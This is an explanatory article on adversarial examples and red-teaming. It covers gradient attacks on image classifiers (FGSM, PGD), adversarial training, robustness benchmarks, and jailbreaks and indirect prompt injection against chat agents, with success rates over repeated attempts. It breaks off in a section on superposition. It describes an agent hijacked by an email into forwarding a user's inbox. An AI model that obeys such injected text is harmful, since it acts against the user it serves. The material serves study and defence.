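# Adversarial examples and automated red-teaming: searching for the unusual failures of AI systems

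## What an adversarial test is

An adversarial example is an input designed to make an AI system fail. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a series of odd moves in a board game, or a paragraph of text. Red-teaming is the wider practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail. In automated red-teaming, a program or another AI model searches for the failures. These failures are usually rare in ordinary use, so a system can score very well on standard tests and still have many of them.

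The subject began with spam filters. A simple filter of the early 2000s gave each word a score and blocked the message if the total was too high, so a spammer could get through by adding innocent words. At a conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could be used to find automatically the words that would get spam past another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions theoretical work from 1988 but also dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. It places the next big step in 2013, when Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients (explained below) to construct inputs that fool neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example". "Red-teaming" comes from security practice, where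 an organisation has its own staff or hired outsiders act as attackers.

### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of pixel brightnesses, and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each label the classifier knows. The output also depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training, often millions or billions of them. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the model as f(x; θ), where θ is the weights, and the correct label as y. The loss L(x, y) is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

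Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Both use a gradient. The attacker's is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y). It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. If the entry is −1, darkening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01. Together, the entries give the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the model's label changes. The difference between the final input x′ and the original x is called the perturbation.

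Text makes this harder, because an attacker can't change one word gradually into another. The attacker can still use gradients to guess which word to swap, but has to search among whole words or pieces of words.

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the pattern of activity that an input produces in those layers is the network's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of fur in an image or the language of a sentence, often as a direction in that activity. Networks can encode more features than they have dimensions, in which case the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

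### The change need not be invisible

Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the input must look normal to a human. The most famous example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a change too small for anyone to see, and pictures like this have led many people to think the change must be invisible. Wiyatno and colleagues require the input to resemble a valid one to a human. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use a broader definition, which counts any input that an attacker supplies and has designed to cause a mistake, with no other requirements.

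There is a good logical reason to prefer the broad version. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for a person, since changing what a person sees in a picture is a perceptible change. For the same reason, they reject the common assumption that an adversarial example is one on which the machine and a human disagree. Their counterexample is judging whether a number is prime, a task with a factually correct answer that a hurried human may well get wrong.

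Real attackers mostly do not try to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers put up with the result. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and there was no sign of gradient methods. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks.

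Much of the research concentrated on tiny perturbations, mainly because they make the problem precise. If the change is small enough, everyone can agree that the correct label has stayed the same, so a new label must be an error. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this setting is a highly limited model of real threats. They defend it as a minimum standard because a model that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, even though one that passes may still fail on larger changes. This argument seems right for a minimum standard, but Gilmer and colleagues fairly criticise defence papers that promised security on that basis.

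### Average performance and worst-case performance

The usual way to measure a model is to run it on hundreds or thousands of ordinary inputs and average the results. This gives very little information about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has a slightly less than 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they can almost never tell this system from one that never fails. An attacker who deliberately searches for the failure has a much better chance of finding it.

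In symbols, average performance is the expected loss over ordinary inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(x,y)\,\big]$$

Worst-case performance puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)\Big]$$

D is a measure of the distance between the original input and the altered one, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker can make. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε. The formula gives the average, over ordinary inputs, of the most damage an attacker can do within the budget.

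A tester can estimate the plain average by sampling, but computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable. In practice, the tester runs the best search available and reports the worst input it found. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, while an unsuccessful one shows only that this search, with this much effort, did not find a failure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

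Worst-case testing is useful even where nobody expects an attacker, because if a strong, sustained search cannot make a system misbehave, chance probably won't either.

### What a chat model receives

A chat model is also a function. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, which holds instructions from the application's developer, followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a browser or an email account, the sequence also holds tool results, such as the text of a web page or the contents of a file. Special markers separate the parts,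 but they all reach the model as one sequence. Nothing in this process prevents the model from treating a sentence on a web page as a command, so it has to learn in training which parts of the sequence to take commands from.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who is trying to get around a rule set by the developer. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from a less trusted source as if it were an instruction from the user or the developer. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent does so, the user is the victim and may have no idea that anything happened. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking". It is also known as "indirect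 prompt injection".

People often confuse the two terms, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Official usage does not help much, because Vassilev and colleagues also recognise a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own message overrides the developer's instructions. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Refusing harmful requests does not protect the person with the email, since forwarding messages is an ordinary request to an agent.

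### Four choices that define a test

Carlini and colleagues say every evaluation should state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The number of attempts must also be specified before a test result can be interpreted.

One is what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of rules. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an input it did not choose and may alter it only in ways that nobody could detect. A looser rule allows any alteration that keeps the content, as in the boxing streams, and an even looser one allows any input that would not arouse suspicion. Sometimes the only requirement is a working payload. Malware, for example, can look like anything as long as it still works as malware. For a chat model, the corresponding question is which text the attacker controls. A jailbreaker writes the entire user message, whereas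 someone attempting a prompt injection may control only one comment on a web page.

Adversarial tests also differ in how much the attacker may see of the target model (the model under test). An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attackers often build the attack on another model whose weights they do have, hoping that it will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the target. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except for small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. This old principle from cryptography leads to the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or tunes for the particular defence.

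The result of an adversarial test depends on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attacks and train the model on them, which is called adversarial training, and the model will then do well against those same attacks. In deployment, the defender usually commits first. CAISI saw the difference when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier tests far better than its predecessor, but when red-teamers developed new attacks specifically for it, the attacks' success rate rose dramatically.

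The tester also has to decide what counts as failure. For a classifier, it can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one specific wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, it may be only the error of passing a malicious program as safe. For a chat model, a judge, which can be a program, a model or a person, has to decide whether the reply actually gives the forbidden help, and the judge's mistakes will distort the result. Safeguards can also fail by blocking a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. A test that ignores false refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

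### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the choice that headlines most often leave out. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack works, and it can look tiny for one attempt and alarming for a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For p = 1% this gives about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 (since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and over 99% after 500. A 1% success rate will not deter an attacker who can automate the attempts and loses almost nothing when one fails.

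Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates often climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, reported a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The likely reason for the gap is that test cases differ in difficulty. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half the cases and never on the rest, the average for a single attempt is 1%, as before, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 43% of the cases and can never break more than half. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, will do better than the formula predicts.

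Success rates against newer models are lower but still rise with repeated attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On the same benchmark, the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts.

None of these numbers applies to a different setting. VentureBeat reviewed Anthropic's published results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the prompt injection failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the safeguards on, it still succeeded 57.1% of the time within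 200 attempts.

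## An image classifier that takes a panda for a gibbon

### The discovery

In December 2013 a group based mainly at Google and New York University reported two strange findings about image classifiers. The second made the paper famous. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They set this up as an optimisation problem, in which r is the perturbation, t is the wrong label they wanted and c is a constant:

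$$\min_r \; c\,\lVert r\rVert + L(x+r,\,t)$$

The first term penalises large changes, and the second is small when the network gives the label t. They solved the problem approximately with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses gradients, and adjusted c to find the smallest change that still produced the label t.

One of their targets was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

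Random noise caused far fewer errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the networks still classified 51% of the images correctly when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced their accuracy to zero.

Many of the altered images also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks with a different architecture or networks trained on a separate half of the data. This is hard to explain if the failures come from random quirks that each network picks up by fitting its training data too closely, because networks with different quirks should not fail on the same images.

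### One step is enough

Each of these searches needed many gradient computations. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one was enough, using a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, then one of the best image classifiers, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the colour values by ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The published figure also shows the perturbation by itself, as a square of coloured static. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that this square is amplified, because the perturbation would be invisible at its true strength.

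The method is called the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss for the correct label, "panda". One backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and discards its size. The attacker then multiplies the signs by ε and adds the result to the image, which moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If a value falls outside the valid range, the attacker sets it to the nearest valid one.

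Discarding the sizes is the best choice under this limit because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so a smaller change to one pixel doesn't allow a larger change to another. For two pixels with the gradient entries used earlier, 3 and −1, and ε = 0.01, the attacker can raise the loss by at most 0.04, and doing so takes the full ε on both. In general, the largest increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries, as long as the loss is close to a straight line over such a short distance.

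Nothing in the formula refers to gibbons. It pushes the image away from "panda", and "gibbon" is where this image happened to land. An attacker who wants a particular label t can use the targeted version, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives as

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The sign is now negative because the attacker wants the loss for t to fall.

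The method also works on whole test sets. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a type of neural network that did well at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still easily read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

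### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. Most earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, meaning that their output might change abruptly between similar inputs.

Consider a linear model with weights w. If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the output changes by the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all the input values. To make this as large as possible, the attacker gives each ηᵢ the size ε and the same sign as its weight, so that every term is positive. With n input values and weights of average size m, the output then moves by

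$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. If the average weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, as in the panda example, the output moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the output is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, a change of this size could take those odds from 1,000 to 1 in favour to more than 35 to 1 against.

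If the signs are random instead, each pixel still changes by 0.007, but about half the terms push the output up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The remainder typically grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388 here. The output moves by around 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or roughly 0.03, which shifts the odds by about 3%. If all the weights have the same size, a random pattern has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of moving the output even a tenth as far as the coordinated pattern does.

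This is why random testing misses failures that a search finds. A classifier may label an image correctly under every noise pattern a tester tries, but an attacker with access to its gradient can still make it mislabel the image in one step.

Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained only on the original digits. A second network, trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, misclassified 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

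Several other results fit the linear account. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, the sign method finds the exact worst case, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Moving an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction changed a maxout network's scores in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. A linear score also keeps growing as the input gets further from the training data, which suggests that a network should be confident even about random noise. When a maxout network trained on digits was given 10,000 images of random noise, it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

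Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, made no such errors on the static. They still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues could not turn this into a practical defence because the deeper RBF networks they tried were hard to train. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

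### Repeating the step

If the loss really were linear within the budget, one step would find the worst case. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so it pays to take a small step, compute the gradient again and continue. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone too far back to the edge of its permitted range. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. It may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 108 and the next step would take it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, and may repeat the whole search from several such points and keep the best result. (The name says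 "descent" because the method goes downhill on minus the loss.)

The repeated step came from earlier work, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Such a search might easily get stuck on a minor peak of the loss and miss a much higher one, so they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended on many different peaks, far apart but all about the same height. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD does. The experiments support this but cannot prove it, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

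### Where the linear account falls short

The success of PGD is evidence that the linear account is incomplete. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained to resist attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 56.1% of the images correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also found damaging perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, a direction that would lower the loss in a linear model.

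Results on ImageNet also suggest that the linear account is a good description only of a small region around each image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step attack produced an error rate of about 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32, measured in brightness levels out of 255. In a linear model, making ε 16 times as large would move the output 16 times as far, which should leave hardly any labels correct.

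The linear explanation also accounts for only part of transfer, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and therefore make the same mistakes. A maxout network and a linear classifier chose the same wrong label for 84.6% of the adversarial examples that both got wrong. The maxout network and an RBF network did so for 54.3%.

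The arithmetic shows how small changes add up for a given set of weights, but it also leaves open the more basic question of why training produces weights that respond to patterns people do not notice. Later work on non-robust features and superposition addresses that question.

### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is to train the network on the attacks. Szegedy's group had tried this, but their search was too slow to produce enough examples. The one-step method made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary and adversarial digits, and generated new adversarial digits as the network changed. Accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. When an attack did succeed, the network's average confidence in its wrong answer was still 81.4%.

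Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The expression after the minimum is the worst-case loss introduced earlier, where δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel. The developer picks the weights θ that make this loss as small as possible. If the final value is close to zero, no attack within the limit can do much harm to a typical image.

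In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their adversarial versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Once the weights change, the old perturbations are no longer the worst ones. But for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case point is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss, by a classical result called Danskin's theorem. Neural networks don't meet its conditions exactly, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

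The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method and a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. A developer who tested such a network only with the one-step attack would think it was safe.

On MNIST, the resulting network still classified more than 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with ε = 0.3. An ordinarily trained version's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack. CIFAR-10 was harder, and ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on its unaltered photographs. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%.

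The method takes much more computation than ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, each training step included seven PGD steps, so each update took about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. The network also has to be larger, because it must give the same answer over a whole box of inputs around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class under adversarial training.

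The protection also depends on the size of the perturbation. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε went a little above the 0.3 used in training.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for image classifiers built to resist attack. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. The set is fixed to stop researchers from testing their own defences with weak attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and found that many of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

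In *VanillaBench* (2026), Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology compares these classifiers with ordinary ones, covering 186 models from the leaderboard. The table below gives the leading results from both sources. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test set | ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
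| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The CIFAR-10 score is much higher than 2017's 45.8%, although the two tests used different attacks. The improvement required 300 million extra synthetic training images, and a change of at most 3% in brightness still makes the classifier fail on more than a quarter of the test set. Progress also seems to have stalled, since Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

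The ImageNet figure may be a little too high. It belongs to a model that uses MeanSparse, a component added after training to filter out small variations in the network's activity. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. Its score fell to 73.10% when an attacker computed gradients using a smooth stand-in for the added component. A similar attack cut the CIFAR-100 version's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet score comes from AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard's maintainers know that a fixed test can produce inflated scores, and in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, they ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

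Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average gap of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap is wider against the best ordinary classifiers. The best one on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, so the leading robust model makes about 12 times as many mistakes. For a company that doesn't expect attackers, the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy. Bunzel rightly complains that papers on robustness rarely report this comparison.

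These scores also cover only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* describes a study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy was lower than that of random guessing.

Large models that take both images and text are still vulnerable to adversarial images. Their developers keep the weights private, so attackers rely on transfer. An attacker typically downloads several open image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and adjusts a picture's pixels until all of them encode, say, a panda much as they would encode a dog. The attacker then sends the picture to the private model and hopes that the same change fools that model's encoder too. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes a test of this kind with four open encoders, 100 photographs and ε = 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget above. The attacks sometimes worked against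 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, but the success rates for the two versions of the attack were roughly 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker knew part of the target model.

Altered images can still fool newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, collected through the companies' ordinary web pages. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

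Attacks can also use physical objects. Wiyatno and colleagues list printed photographs, eyeglass frames, altered stop signs and a 3D-printed turtle among the objects that researchers had used to fool classifiers by 2019. A camera sees such an object from changing angles and in changing light, so a perturbation tuned to one image would stop working. Attackers usually simulate many random views and follow the gradient of the average loss over them, so that the pattern works from most positions. The pattern generally has to be much stronger than the one added to the panda image, and people can often see it, although they may take it for graffiti or decoration.

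## Why classifiers respond to patterns people do not use

Researchers have tested in detail two explanations for why training gives faint patterns so much weight. The first is that these patterns predict the label in ordinary photographs, even though people ignore them. The second is superposition, in which the directions that represent features overlap, so a small push on many of them can also shift the one that decides the label.

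### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the first explanation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps it predict the label. A texture too faint for people to notice is as useful to the network as ears and a tail if it predicts the label equally well.

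They make this precise for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this is still true after the attacker has picked the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

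A useful non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. A made-up example shows why training favours the fragile feature in such a model. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture. The first is obvious to people and averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a faint texture that averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives the obvious one a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 40. It gets 98.7% of pictures right, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the obvious measurement. But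 an attacker who can shift the measurements by 0.2 cuts the accuracy of the classifier that uses both to about 9%, while the one that uses only the obvious measurement still gets 79%.

In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as treating each measurement as noisier than it is. The faint measurement has a tiny variance, so it loses most of its weight, and the classifier becomes more robust but less accurate.

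### Training on wrong labels

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove these features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced much the same response in the filter's last internal layer as the original did, then gave it the original's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified normal photographs well and also resisted attacks. When they used an ordinary network as the filter instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

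Their decisive experiment goes the other way and keeps only the non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a standard set of images.
2. Pick a wrong label for each training image, and use the classifier's gradient to perturb the image slightly until the classifier gives that label.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong label. To a person, the training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
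5. Test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs that it has never seen.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, the wrong label was chosen at random. In the second, it depended on the true class, so every image of a dog, for example, was labeled "frog". The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
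|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. A network that learned from the visible content of those images would label every dog a frog, and would score close to zero on normal photographs. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in real photographs.

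The random-label version is weaker evidence because visible features can leak into it. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. When the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so a shift of 0.1 towards the assigned label is enough for the new network to learn from. With fixed labels, a dog relabelled "cat" starts at −1 and only gets to −0.9, so the visible feature still points to the wrong answer. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this leakage explains at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version.

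Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might just be copying the classifier that produced the perturbations. The same MIT team answered him and other critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the new network picks up the old one's features, but point out that this could make it accurate only if those features worked on real photographs. The new network therefore learns useful patterns by copying them from the old one.

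This explanation also accounts for transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will find many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a standard network, ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

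### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples fool one network but rarely cause the same error in others. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that made the target model give a chosen wrong label while the ten others still gave the right one. With ε = 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD attacks. But they caused the same error in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

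The new attacks' perturbations also did not help other networks learn to classify normal images. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these attacks, the resulting network scored 2.5% on normal images, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations came from PGD. It scored 75.9% when Nakkiran counted the shifted labels as correct, so it had learned to match the visible content to those labels.

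Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

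Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs in the training process won't be enough. They had made the same point in a footnote to the original paper. They also think Nakkiran's main result supports their account of transfer, because other networks could not learn anything from the attacks that no longer transferred.

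I think the reply shows that useful non-robust features exist, but how much networks rely on them is less certain. Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks trained on fixed wrong labels followed the faint patterns more than the visible content. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment using PGD with a per-pixel limit, the network followed the visible content more, giving the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7% of the time. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead, the network followed the faint patterns slightly more, giving the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time. The balance depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

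Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust one that has the same value on every real image, so every dataset has "non-robust features" by this definition. The relabelling experiment therefore supports this explanation more than the formulas do.

### More features than dimensions

The second explanation concerns how a network stores features. Suppose each feature i has a direction fᵢ of length 1 in a layer's activity, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The layer's activity is then the sum of all the aᵢfᵢ. To find out how strongly feature j is present, later layers measure the activity along fⱼ. If all the directions are perpendicular, they get exactly aⱼ. But a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference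 Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a common ImageNet network has to separate 1,000 classes in a layer of that size. Some directions must overlap, and the measurement of feature j then includes an unwanted amount:

$$\text{interference on } j \;=\; \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\langle f_i, f_j\rangle$$

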